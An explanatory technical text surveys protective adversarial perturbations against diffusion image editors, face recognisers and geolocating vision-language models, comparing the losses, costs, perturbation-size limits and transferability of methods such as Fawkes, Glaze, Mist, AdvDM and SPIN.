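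Zhang and colleagues present Fawkes and LowKey as a response to earlier work that optimised directly against the recogniser the operator would use. Both methods need only surrogate embedding networks. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through a surrogate, which takes little computation compared with running an image generator. However, the embedding discards most of what the picture shows, so a perturbation that changes the embedding may do little to an editor that never computes one. A different recogniser may also still place the altered face close to the owner's other photos.

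### Moving the latent code of an editor

For a latent diffusion model, attacking the encoder that turns the picture into a latent takes the least computation. Salman and colleagues use the targeted loss above, with $z_T$ as the latent of a plain grey picture. This needs neither the denoiser nor a prompt. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, measured 8 seconds and 6.5 GB of graphics memory per picture for 100 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without a graphics card, the same computation took a little over five minutes.

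The loss does not depend on the prompt, so the perturbation can be computed without guessing the operator's instruction. But the prompt still influences the edit, as the wedding suits in the tennis photo showed, and the perturbation does not directly attack editors that use a different encoder.

Glaze, which protects artists' styles, uses the same kind of loss with a different target. The protector first has a style-transfer program $\Omega$ redraw the artwork in another style $T$, for example turning a charcoal portrait into an oil painting. The perturbation then moves the latent of the original artwork toward that of the redrawn one:

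$$\min_{\delta} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(\Omega(x, T))\|_2^2.$$

The two pictures show the same scene, so most of the difference between their latents comes from style. The perturbation, which again has a perceptual size limit, can be used to reduce that difference instead of moving a portrait's latent towards that of a grey square. This requires a style-transfer model as well as the encoder, and the result depends on how well that model separates style from content.

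### Raising the denoising error

AdvDM, another method first proposed to protect artists, acts on the denoiser. Its loss is the same quantity that the developers minimised when they trained the model, except that the weights now stay fixed and the picture changes. With $\eta$ for the random noise, to keep it apart from the budget $\epsilon$, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t, \eta} \, \|\eta - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|_2^2, \qquad z_t = a_t\, \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + b_t\, \eta,$$

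where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise at time step $t$. At each PGD step, the protector draws a new $t$ and new noise, runs the denoiser once and backpropagates through it and the encoder. The perturbation ends up making the picture hard for the model to denoise at many noise levels. Anti-DreamBooth adapts this loss to operators who fine-tune the model.

This loss is only indirectly related to the edit. A large error at one randomly chosen step may matter little if later steps correct it, and Gu and colleagues argue that later denoising can weaken such effects. DiffusionGuard focuses on the early steps, where errors are more likely to change the overall layout.

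Mist combines both approaches. It raises the denoising error and at the same time moves the latent toward that of a chosen target picture $x_T$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; w\, \mathbb{E}_{t, \eta} \, \|\eta - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|_2^2 \;-\; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_T)\|_2^2.$$

The weight $w$ balances the two terms, which can push a pixel's value in opposite directions. *DCT-Shield* describes both AdvDM and Mist as weighted combinations with a target image, but Gu and colleagues describe AdvDM as optimising only the denoising loss, which matches the first formula.

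### Differentiating through the whole edit

The most direct method is to run the editor and change the picture until the finished edit is useless. Salman and colleagues' diffusion attack does this with

$$\min_{\delta} \|f(x+\delta) - x_T\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the complete editor, including encoder, prompt, denoising steps and decoder, and $x_T$ is a grey or random picture. The protector needs all the components and has to choose a prompt.

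Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, so they backpropagated through only a few steps. Lee and colleagues found that the attack still took 212 seconds and 31 GB of memory per picture, or 45 minutes without a graphics card.

The diffusion attack's extra computation improves the result for the instruction used during optimisation, but the advantage may disappear with other instructions. Gu and colleagues compared edits of protected and unprotected pictures using SSIM, a similarity score on which lower values mean more disruption. On Stable Diffusion 3, the diffusion attack scored 0.57 and the encoder attack 0.67 with the original instruction, but they scored 0.70 and 0.69 with five other instructions. On the editor InstructPix2Pix, the scores were 0.40 and 0.47 with the original instruction, and 0.50 and 0.49 with others. The diffusion attack apparently fits the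 perturbation to one edit, while the encoder attack never uses the instruction.

### Intermediate features and early predictions

Between the encoder and the finished edit, the protector can act on features inside the denoiser:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\ell} \|h_\ell(x+\delta) - h_\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. Dong and colleagues' method SIFM belongs to this group, and Semantic Attack does something similar with the cross-attention maps that link regions of the picture to words in the prompt. The gradient path is short because the protector does not have to run the full edit. The protector does have to know which layers matter, and changes inside the denoiser can still fade before the edit is complete.

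SPIN, by Gu and colleagues, is designed to keep the gradient path short while measuring the effect on the final result. Before optimisation, the protector runs the full edit once on the unprotected picture and stores the final latent, $z_{\text{ref}}$. In each PGD iteration, the editor performs its first denoising step on the protected picture and produces four versions of the next state, each with different noise. The denoiser makes one prediction for each version, which the protector uses to estimate that version's final latent.

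For a model that predicts noise, the estimate comes from rearranging $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \eta$:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)}{a_t}.$$

Take a latent with a single entry, $z_0 = 1$, and let $a_t = 0.8$, $b_t = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Then $z_t = 1.1$. If the denoiser predicts 0.5, the estimate is 1, as it should be. If a perturbation causes it to predict 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.85. SPIN searches for perturbations that move these estimates away from the reference, by maximising the average cosine distance over the $K = 4$ versions:

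$$\hat{J}(\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - \frac{\langle \hat{z}_0^{(k)}, z_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|\hat{z}_0^{(k)}\|_2 \, \|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right).$$

This distance is 0 for latents that point in the same direction and 1 for latents at right angles. SPIN can start from $\delta = 0$ because the rough estimates differ from the reference even before the picture changes.

Gu and colleagues checked whether the estimate is a good substitute by running the full edit afterwards. On Stable Diffusion 3, the final latents of protected and unprotected edits were 0.06 apart with a random perturbation. The distance rose to 0.28 when they optimised the perturbation using a single estimate and to 0.31 with four. Most of the effect therefore comes from predicting the final result, and branching adds less. Branching later would make the estimates more accurate, but they would also differ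 less from one another, which reduces the benefit of having several.

Gu and colleagues also timed seven methods on the same graphics card, at the same resolution and with the same optimisation budget. The table leaves out another method, SDS, which took 10.7 seconds per picture. The success rates are for Stable Diffusion 3, as scored by their two automated judges.

| Method | What the loss acts on | Seconds per picture | Success, original instruction | Success, five other instructions |
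|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | Latent | 8.4 | 58% | 67% |
| AdvDM | Denoising error | 14.9 | 84% | 68% |
| SPIN | Early estimates of the edit | 16.0 | 90% | 85% |
| SIFM | Intermediate features | 19.3 | 82% | 69% |
| Mist | Latent and denoising error | 25.6 | 56% | 66% |
| Diffusion attack | Finished edit | 311.0 | 66% | 64% |

With new instructions, every method except SPIN succeeds between 64% and 69% of the time, although the slowest takes 37 times as long as the fastest. The encoder attack uses no instruction, yet it does better with the new instructions than with the original one, so the drops for AdvDM and SIFM probably understate how closely those perturbations fit the original instruction. SPIN's lead is large, but the team that developed the method reported it, and independent confirmation would make it more convincing.

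### Vision-language models

GeoShield and ReasonBreak protect photos from multimodal models that try to work out where someone took them. A simple loss for this purpose uses an image encoder $V$ and a text encoder $T$ whose developers trained them together, so that a picture and a matching caption receive similar vectors:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \cos\big(V(x+\delta), T(c)\big) - \cos\big(V(x+\delta), T(c')\big).$$

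Here $c$ might be "a street in Lisbon" and $c'$ "a street in Oslo". Minimising the first term moves the picture away from the true location, and the second moves it toward a false one. The protector needs only the two encoders, not a denoiser or a language model, so each step takes little compute.

But a single vector for the whole picture may be too coarse a target. Many multimodal models pass a separate vector for each patch to the language model, which could still read a street sign after the whole-picture vector has moved. The protector can instead focus on the parts of the picture that reveal the location. Zhang and colleagues classify GeoShield and ReasonBreak as content-adaptive, but not Fawkes or LowKey.

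### Averaging over noise, prompts and masks

An editor's output depends on random noise $\omega$, the instruction $c$ and, when the user wants to redraw only part of the picture, a mask $m$. The protector knows none of them in advance. A perturbation for a single combination may exploit details that disappear with the next one, so protectors can optimise an average instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega, c, m} \, L(\delta; \omega, c, m).$$

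In practice, they draw a few combinations, average the gradients and then take the sign. The order matters because one large gradient can outweigh several small ones. If the gradients for one colour value are 3, $-1$ and $-1$ under three draws of noise, their average is positive and the value goes up, even though lowering it would raise the loss in two of the three draws. The average loss can therefore rise while protection gets worse in most of the sampled cases.

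AdvDM draws fresh noise at each step, which covers many cases over a run but makes individual gradients erratic. Gu and colleagues draw their noise once and reuse it for all 20 steps, which gives PGD a stable objective to maximise but risks overfitting to those draws. They test the finished perturbation with noise that was not used to optimise it. Salman and colleagues look for a random seed that gives a realistic edit of the original image, then use the same seed for the protected version. Matching the seeds isolates the effect of the perturbation but gives no direct evidence about other seeds.

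More samples take more time, but SPIN limits the increase by sharing the first denoising step across its four versions. Going from one version to four raises the time on Stable Diffusion 3 from 10.5 to 16.0 seconds. Eight versions take 27.1 seconds and bring no consistent improvement. On InstructPix2Pix with new instructions, the PSNR between protected and unprotected edits, where lower values mean more disruption, falls from 15.5 with one version to 14.1 with four, then rises to 14.5 with eight.

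SPIN varies only the noise and uses a single instruction. Its better results with new instructions suggest that varying the noise can partly substitute for varying the text. To average over instructions directly, the protector would have to guess what operators might ask for, and each added instruction would leave less of the same budget for the others.

Masks cause a more basic problem because an editor that fully redraws a region largely ignores the original pixels there, so the perturbation has to act through the rest of the picture. DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, another protection against such editing, both need a mask during optimisation. If the operator later selects a larger area than that mask covers, part of the perturbation may not affect the edit. Averaging over many masks makes the perturbation less dependent on one guess but can weaken its effect for each mask. The same averaging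 can be applied to compression and purification.

### Training once to protect many pictures

All the procedures so far start again for each picture. A learned protector moves most of the work into training. It is a second network, $h_\phi$, that takes a picture and produces a perturbation in one pass. The developers adjust its weights $\phi$ on a large collection of pictures while the editor stays frozen:

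$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \, L\big(x + h_\phi(x)\big), \qquad \|h_\phi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $L$ is now a loss to lower, such as the distance to a grey edit. DiffVax uses a learned network of this kind for editors that redraw a masked region. FastProtect instead prepares several perturbations in advance and combines them to suit each picture.

A universal pattern goes further, because every picture receives the same $\delta$ and protection consists of one addition. Lee and colleagues compared the cost of these approaches:

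| Method | Seconds per picture | Graphics memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 8.01 | 6.51 |
| Semantic Attack | 55.66 | 9.08 |
| DiffusionGuard | 156.97 | 5.13 |
| AdvPaint | 183.27 | 19.59 |
| Diffusion attack | 212.46 | 30.84 |
| DiffVax | 0.08 | 5.45 |
| FastProtect | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Universal pattern | about 0 | 0 |

The first five methods optimise each picture separately, and the last three do not. DiffVax still needs a mask for each picture. FastProtect takes 2.8 seconds without a graphics card, so it could run on an ordinary computer. These times are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, who used a different editor and fewer steps.

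The universal pattern takes almost no computation to apply, but it must first be trained. Lee and colleagues train it for 20 rounds on 10,000 picture-prompt pairs. Their published algorithm updates the pattern after each pair, for a total of 200,000 updates, each using gradients at five noise levels. A method that takes 100 steps per picture would make as many updates after 2,000 pictures. Training a universal pattern would therefore be wasteful for one person with a holiday album, but reasonable for a platform or for software that many people download.

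Their training procedure is PGD with one change. The same $\delta$ carries over from one picture to the next, so it keeps only what helps across the collection. The loss combines a targeted and an untargeted part. Let $C_\ell(u, c)$ be the output of cross-attention layer $\ell$ for picture $u$ and prompt $c$, and let $x_T$ be a picture of the target concept, such as a tiger, with the prompt $c_T$. The two parts are

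$$L_{\text{inj}} = \sum_\ell \|C_\ell(x+\delta, c_T) - C_\ell(x_T, c_T)\|_2^2,$$

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_\ell \|C_\ell(x+\delta, c) - C_\ell(x, c)\|_2^2.$$

Minimising the first, targeted part makes the denoiser respond to the protected picture as if it showed a tiger, while minimising the second, untargeted part moves its response away from what the picture shows. The targeted part accounts for most of the effect. The PSNR between protected and unprotected edits, where lower means a larger difference, was 16.11 with the untargeted part alone, 14.41 with the targeted part alone and 14.19 with both. A likely reason is that different pictures have different directions of easiest change, which partly cancel when one pattern is used for all of them. A common target would give them a shared direction.

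The targeted part can be trained without real photographs. When Lee and colleagues trained it on random jigsaw-like pictures, the PSNR was 14.68, slightly lower than for the encoder attack (14.75) and the diffusion attack (14.71), both of which optimise a separate perturbation for each picture. The universal pattern also had a smaller budget, 10/255 compared with 16/255 for the other two attacks.

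Optimising a perturbation for each picture could in principle find the universal pattern and improve on it, so it would be surprising if one fixed pattern were really stronger. The methods compared also use different losses, and the advantage may come from the tiger target. It also depends on the pictures. The figures above come from 500 generated images, but on a set of real photographs the full universal pattern and the encoder attack tied at 14.71, and the diffusion attack did slightly better at 14.50. However, 20 online workers in a small study ranked the universal pattern's disruption well above that of both attacks, at 3.86 on a five-point scale against 2.49 and 2.23.

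A learned protector computes the perturbation in one pass, whereas PGD takes many, and the evidence for a loss of strength is clearer here. Edits of images protected by FastProtect had a PSNR of 16.44 and stayed closer to the unprotected edits than those made under the encoder and diffusion attacks. DiffVax gave mixed results against DiffusionGuard on masked editing with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It disrupted edits slightly more by PSNR, where lower is more disruptive (17.64 against 18.10), but less by LPIPS, a perceptual distance where higher is more disruptive (0.357 against 0.448).

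Unlike per-picture perturbations, a universal pattern can be extracted from one picture and removed from others. If the protection tool is public, an operator can obtain $\delta$ by running the tool on a plain grey picture and subtracting the grey. Subtracting $\delta$ from any other picture with the same pattern then restores the original, except for colour values changed by clipping or compression. In response to the risk of reverse-engineering, Lee and colleagues show that training can produce different patterns, even for the same target. Using different patterns helps only while the operator cannot collect them or work out which one a picture contains.

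## How the size limit is chosen

A larger size limit usually strengthens the protection but makes the change easier to see. Protectors have not agreed on a standard limit. Most of the methods described so far cap the change to each colour value at between 8/255 and 16/255, while Fawkes and Glaze limit a perceptual measure of the change instead. The cap alone is a poor guide to how the protected picture will look.

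### Two ways to measure size

Take a picture with $n$ colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The two usual measures of a perturbation are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows every colour value to change by at most eight of the 255 steps. An $L_2$ limit restricts the total change instead, so the protector can spread it evenly or concentrate it in a few pixels.

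If every value moves by the full $\epsilon$, the $L_2$ size is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, the largest that the cap allows. This also gives the lowest possible PSNR between the original and the protected picture:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{n}{\|\delta\|_2^2} \;\ge\; -20 \log_{10} \epsilon.$$

For the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 colour picture, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 887.

| Cap $\epsilon$ | Largest $L_2$ size | Lowest PSNR | Black square turned white with the same $L_2$ size |
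|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13.9 | 36.1 dB | 8 by 8 pixels |
| 8/255 | 27.8 | 30.1 dB | 16 by 16 pixels |
| 16/255 | 55.6 | 24.0 dB | 32 by 32 pixels |

As the last column shows, an $L_2$ limit of 27.8 would permit either a faint change over the whole picture or a conspicuous white square in one corner. The $L_\infty$ limit rules out the square, which may be why $L_\infty$ limits are so common in this field.

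An $L_2$ size also depends on the resolution. Shan reports an average $L_2$ size of 5.44 for Fawkes, which works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If that figure is on the 0–1 scale, the typical change is about 3.6/255 per colour value. The same change per colour value at 512 by 512 would have an $L_2$ size of about 12.4.

A perturbation rarely changes every pixel by the full amount its cap allows. Gu and colleagues used a cap of 8/255, at which the lowest possible PSNR is 30.1 dB. They measured an average PSNR of 31.7 dB for pictures protected by the encoder attack and 35.4 dB for those protected by SPIN, which correspond to typical changes of about 6.6/255 and 4.3/255.

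The meaning of a size limit also depends on the scale used for colour values. Many diffusion programs store these values between −1 and 1, and a shift of 8/255 on that scale is only 4/255 on the 0–1 scale. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* gives its baselines' step sizes on the −1 to 1 scale but doesn't state the scale of its 12/255 cap. The cap may be equivalent to 6/255 on the 0–1 scale. The protected pictures' average PSNRs of 33.2 to 35.6 dB are consistent with this, since they are all above the 32.6 dB minimum for a cap of that size. They are also consistent with a cap of 12/255 on the 0–1 scale, but most changes to the colour values would then have to be far below the cap, which would be a little surprising after 100 or more steps.

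### Why equal limits can look different

If every value in a patch of clear sky moves up or down by 8/255, people may see grain or blotches, because neighbouring pixels there were almost identical and the new pattern is the only texture. In a patch of gravel, neighbouring pixels might already differ by 40/255 or more, so the same change is hard to see.

SSIM, which compares pictures window by window, captures some of this. Let the original window have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and add a perturbation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$ that is unrelated to the picture's own pattern. With the usual constant of 0.0009, which keeps the ratio stable in flat areas, SSIM becomes

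$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2 + 0.0009}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + 0.0009}.$$

For $s = 8/255$, this is 0.48 in a flat window and 0.98 in a window with $\sigma = 40/255$, although the pixel error is the same in both.

The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the kind of picture. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* measured LPIPS, where lower values mean a less visible change, for portraits and paintings. The encoder attack scored 0.226 on the portraits and 0.115 on the paintings, although its pixel error was slightly larger on the paintings. The other eight baselines followed the same pattern. Brushwork probably hides a perturbation better than smooth skin, though the two collections differ in other ways. A size limit that suits an oil painting may therefore be too high for a portrait or a flat-coloured cartoon.

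### Limits based on perception

Fawkes limits the structural dissimilarity, usually defined as $\text{DSSIM} = (1 - \text{SSIM})/2$. Shan sets the limit $\rho$ at 0.007, which corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986. If this limit applied to each window separately, it would allow a change of about 0.9/255 in the flat window and 6.8/255 in the gravel, by the formula above. But DSSIM is normally averaged over the picture, so the protector can exceed these amounts in one place by changing the picture less elsewhere.

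Shan describes the change at 0.007 as barely detectable by the naked eye. The dissertation supports this with pairs of pictures and earlier work that treats DSSIM values up to 0.2 as imperceptible. That threshold seems generous, because it corresponds to an SSIM of 0.6, not far from the 0.48 of the flat window with visible grain.

Glaze limits the perturbation using LPIPS, which passes the original and protected pictures through a frozen image-recognition network, compares their activations at several layers and adds up the weighted differences. LPIPS can distinguish changes in texture and shape that have the same pixel error. However, because it is itself a neural network, a protector who optimises against it could find changes that LPIPS scores as small but people notice.

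A perceptual limit makes projection harder. With an $L_\infty$ cap, the protector just clips each value, but no simple formula gives the nearest picture with a DSSIM of 0.007. Fawkes therefore adds a penalty to its loss:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|_2 + \lambda \max\big(\text{DSSIM}(x, x+\delta) - \rho,\; 0\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the picture stays within the limit, so the search can move the face embedding $\Phi$ toward that of the target photo $x_T$. Beyond the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. If DSSIM reaches 0.009, which is 0.002 over the limit, and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the penalty is 2, and the next step will go back toward the limit unless the gain in the embedding outweighs the penalty. The limit is soft because a small $\lambda$ may let the final picture exceed it. To keep colours valid without clipping, Fawkes writes each colour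 value as a tanh function of a free variable and optimises that variable.

Many papers use scores such as PSNR and LPIPS to judge whether people will accept the protected image. For Glaze, Shan asked artists whether they would post the protected artwork in place of the original. Their willingness fell as the perturbation budget rose, while the protection against style copying improved. This question is more useful to a protector than a test of whether viewers can detect any change, because an artist may notice a faint texture and still publish the picture. Artists may also be stricter about their own work than the people who see it online.

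### Budgets that vary across the picture

A protector can also keep the cap but vary it by location. Each colour value gets its own limit, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon_i$, low in the sky and high in the gravel. Projection is as simple as before, since each change is clipped to its own limit. In a linear model, the largest possible gain changes from $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ to $\sum_i \epsilon_i |w_i|$. Lowering the cap in the sky therefore reduces this gain only slightly if the model gives those pixels small weights, but by much more if the weights are large.

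The protector can also choose which frequencies to change. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a small image patch as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine checks. The protector can optimise the strengths of these patterns instead of the pixel values, as *DCT-Shield* does, or leave some patterns unchanged.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary $L_\infty$ limit and uses the loss to steer the search toward fine patterns. Its method, AntiPure, targets the diffusion model that an operator might use to clean the picture. At each step, it takes that model's estimate of the clean picture, splits it into patches and applies a DCT to each one. It then raises the average strength of the quarter of the patterns that are finest both horizontally and vertically,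 which leaves broad shapes and shading mostly unchanged.

Yang and colleagues compared five methods on celebrity portraits under the same limit. With AlexNet as the network inside LPIPS, AntiPure had the lowest score at 0.139, compared with 0.147 for Mist and 0.202 for AdvDM. With VGG, Mist scored lowest at 0.276 and AntiPure was second at 0.284. On another set of faces, Mist had a middling score with AlexNet but by far the worst with VGG. A claim that one perturbation is less visible than another may therefore depend on which network LPIPS uses.

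Fine patterns can make a perturbation hard to see, but compression and resizing tend to remove them before coarser ones.

### The limits in use

The table lists the limits that eight methods use in their own experiments. Nightshade, another of the tools in Shan's dissertation, perturbs pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word and, for example, draws cats when asked for dogs. RID and PDM are learned protectors. RID produces a perturbation in one pass, while PDM, the method proposed in *Fast and Strong Image Protection*, is a diffusion model that builds it up over many steps.

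| Method | Limit | How it computes the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 16/255 | 200 steps of 2/255 for each picture |
| PDM | 12/255 | 50 sampling steps at 512×512, after training |
| RID | 12/255 | One pass at 512×512, after training |
| Universal pattern | 10/255 | 200,000 updates in training, then one addition |
| SPIN | 8/255 | 20 steps of 1/255 for each picture |
| Fawkes | DSSIM 0.007 | 1,000 steps at 224×224 for each picture |
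| Nightshade | LPIPS 0.07 | A separate optimisation for each picture |
| Glaze | LPIPS 0.05 or 0.1 | A separate optimisation for each artwork |

There is no fixed conversion between the three kinds of limit. At a cap of 8/255, SPIN's pictures have an average LPIPS of 0.119. This is above both of Glaze's budgets, but the two methods were tested on different pictures and may have used different networks to compute LPIPS. Even within one experiment, the measures can rank attacks differently. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the encoder attack had a larger pixel error than SPIN but a lower LPIPS (0.093).

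Different papers also use different settings for the same method. Lee and colleagues kept the encoder attack's cap but took half as many steps, while *Fast and Strong Image Protection* used a cap of 12/255 and 100 smaller steps. Reported results for the encoder attack should therefore include the cap and step count.

### What a larger budget buys

Fawkes works well below its usual size limit when the owner and the tracker use the same face-embedding network. Shan gradually raised the DSSIM limit and found that the tracker misidentified every clean test photo of the owner once the limit passed 0.005. When the owner's network was much less robust to small changes than the tracker's, protection succeeded less often, and raising the limit helped. A protector who picks the smallest limit that works on a known model may therefore set it too low for an unknown one.

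*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* tested five size limits and two losses against an operator who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5. The experiment used ten people and ten artists. Both losses use the denoiser's error (predicted noise minus true noise) on the protected picture, $r_p$, and its average error on one chosen target picture, $r_t$. The exact matching loss makes $r_p$ as close as possible to $r_t$, while the projection loss only increases the part of $r_p$ that points in the direction of $r_t$.

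The scores below measure how well the fine-tuned model reproduces the person's face or the artist's style, so lower scores mean stronger protection. Without protection, the scores are 0.406 for faces and 0.414 for paintings.

| Cap | Faces, matching | Faces, projection | Paintings, matching | Paintings, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.434 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.428 |
| 4/255 | 0.464 | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.398 |
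| 8/255 | 0.457 | 0.134 | 0.359 | 0.248 |
| 12/255 | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.315 | 0.157 |
| 16/255 | 0.316 | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.133 |

With the projection loss, a limit of 2/255 gives no protection, and the largest improvement comes between 4/255 and 8/255. The exact-matching loss needs a limit four times as large, 16/255, to protect faces slightly better than the projection loss does at 4/255.

Expanding the matching loss shows why it wastes part of its budget:

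$$\|r_p - r_t\|_2^2 = \|r_p\|_2^2 - 2\langle r_p, r_t\rangle + \|r_t\|_2^2.$$

The middle term moves the error toward the target, as intended. But minimising the first term makes the denoiser's error smaller, which the operator also does during fine-tuning. The measurements fit this explanation. With exact matching, the average size of $r_p$ falls from 38.6 at 2/255 to 32.5 at 16/255, compared with 40.5 for unprotected pictures. With projection, it rises from 43.0 to 53.7.

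For SPIN, Gu and colleagues set the limit at 8/255 because they found that larger budgets changed the edits only a little more and made the protected picture visibly worse. The benefit levels off earlier than in the fine-tuning experiment, where the face score falls by another three quarters between 8/255 and 16/255. The measure may be part of the reason, because once an edit bears no resemblance to the reference, a stronger perturbation cannot make the two much more different.

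### How a generous budget can inflate apparent transfer

A perturbation may spoil the output of two models because it exploits a weakness they share, or simply because it damages the picture. The larger the size limit, the harder it is to tell these two causes apart.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the common test, which caps the perturbation at 16/255 and counts any wrong label as a success, overestimates transfer. Their main test uses a cap of 4/255. They study attacks on image classifiers and their defences, so an ordinary attacker adds the perturbation and no image editor is involved.

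The table shows how well perturbations computed on one classifier, ResNet-50, transfer to three others. It gives the average share of pictures that those three got wrong, out of 500 that all four models had labelled correctly. The last column counts only pictures given one particular wrong label. PGD is the plain method, and the other three methods include techniques meant to improve transfer.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen wrong label, 16/255 |
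|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, the perturbations had mostly stopped working on the other models. The search still worked, since all four attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself at least 96% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested eight purifiers, which process a picture before it reaches the classifier. They used PGD to optimise perturbations against a ninth purifier and its classifier, then tested them on the other eight and on the classifier without a purifier. The average success rate was 80.4% at a cap of 4/255, 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. At 4/255, the rates for individual purifiers ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%. At 16/255, every purifier failed on every picture, so the results at that cap can't be used to rank them.

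Damage to the picture is unlikely to explain all of this. Plain PGD at 16/255 changed the other classifiers' labels only 6.2% of the time, so a perturbation of that size does not necessarily make these pictures unrecognisable to them. Against the purifiers, the attack at 16/255 still produced the chosen wrong label in 82.3% of cases, which is hard to attribute to general damage. A larger size limit probably also amplifies weaknesses that the models share. All the purifiers in this setting feed the same classifier, so the percentages do not estimate how well a protected portrait would survive in an unknown editor.

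Random noise under the same size limit is a useful control for protective perturbations. On Stable Diffusion 3, Gu and colleagues found that random noise lowered the PSNR between protected and unprotected edits to 20.8 dB. EditShield lowered it to 19.9 dB and the encoder attack to 19.0 dB, so both disrupted the edits only slightly more than noise did. SPIN lowered it to 11.2 dB. The difference was much clearer on InstructPix2Pix, where noise gave 19.8 dB and the encoder attack 13.9 dB. Without the control, a reader could credit the encoder attack with an effect on Stable Diffusion 3 that noise mostly reproduces.

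An owner might not care why an edit fails, as long as the protected picture still looks acceptable. But if the edit fails mainly because of general damage to the picture, ordinary noise or a visible watermark might work just as well, without optimisation.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Methods given the same cap may still change an image by different amounts, because one may use more of the cap than another. At the same cap, PDM's portraits had a PSNR of 33.6 dB, lower than for any of the nine baselines. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* therefore also tested PDM with its perturbation scaled down until its LPIPS was below that of eight of the nine. The face score rose from 0.061 to 0.084 but stayed well below the best baseline's 0.151, so a more visible change does not explain PDM's advantage on this surrogate.

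A comparison of methods should also use the same pictures, resolution and file format for each one. Yang and colleagues saved one set of portraits as JPEG files and attributed the weaker protection on that set to compression. The comparison should test every method against the same operator model, with the same instructions and random noise, and include unprotected and randomly perturbed pictures as controls.

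Search effort is harder to equalise. Gu and colleagues gave all methods the same optimisation budget when comparing speed, which may favour methods that improve quickly. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* kept each baseline's official schedule, and the time per picture ranged from a fraction of a second to 28 minutes. Those schedules may work better at the size limits their developers chose than at a new limit. Reporting both the time and the number of steps lets readers judge whether a method did worse because its loss function was weak or because its search was short.

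A single cap can also favour one method by chance. On the paintings in the budget experiment, exact matching scored slightly better than projection at 2/255 and 4/255, and clearly worse from 8/255 upward. The differences at the small caps may be noise, but a test at 4/255 alone would have shown the two losses to be about equal. Plotting protection against measured visibility over several caps avoids this problem.

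## Why a perturbation made on one model affects another

The protector computes a perturbation from the surrogate's gradients, but the target model's response depends on its own gradients. Whether the perturbation transfers therefore depends on how well the two agree. For a small perturbation, a single fraction measures this agreement.

### The first-order account

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the picture, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss. For a small perturbation, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

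$$L_t(x+\delta) \approx L_t(x) + g_t \cdot \delta.$$

The protector knows only $g_s$ and takes the step $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_s)$. This raises the target's loss by about $\epsilon\, g_t \cdot \text{sign}(g_s)$. With access to the target, the protector would use $\text{sign}(g_t)$ instead and gain $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$. The surrogate therefore delivers this fraction of the best possible gain:

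$$A = \frac{g_t \cdot \text{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1}.$$

Suppose a picture has four colour values, the target's gradient is $g_t = (3, -1, 0.5, 2)$ and the surrogate's is $g_s = (1, -2, -1, 1)$. The step raises the target's loss by $\epsilon(3 + 1 - 0.5 + 2) = 5.5\epsilon$. The best possible gain is $6.5\epsilon$, so $A$ is 85%. The surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign only for the third value, where the target's slope is small. If the sign were wrong for the first value instead, the gain would be $0.5\epsilon$, or 8% of the best.

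Under an $L_\infty$ limit, only the signs of $g_s$ matter. For an $L_2$ limit, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding fraction as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example it is only 65%, because the sizes of the surrogate's slopes also matter.

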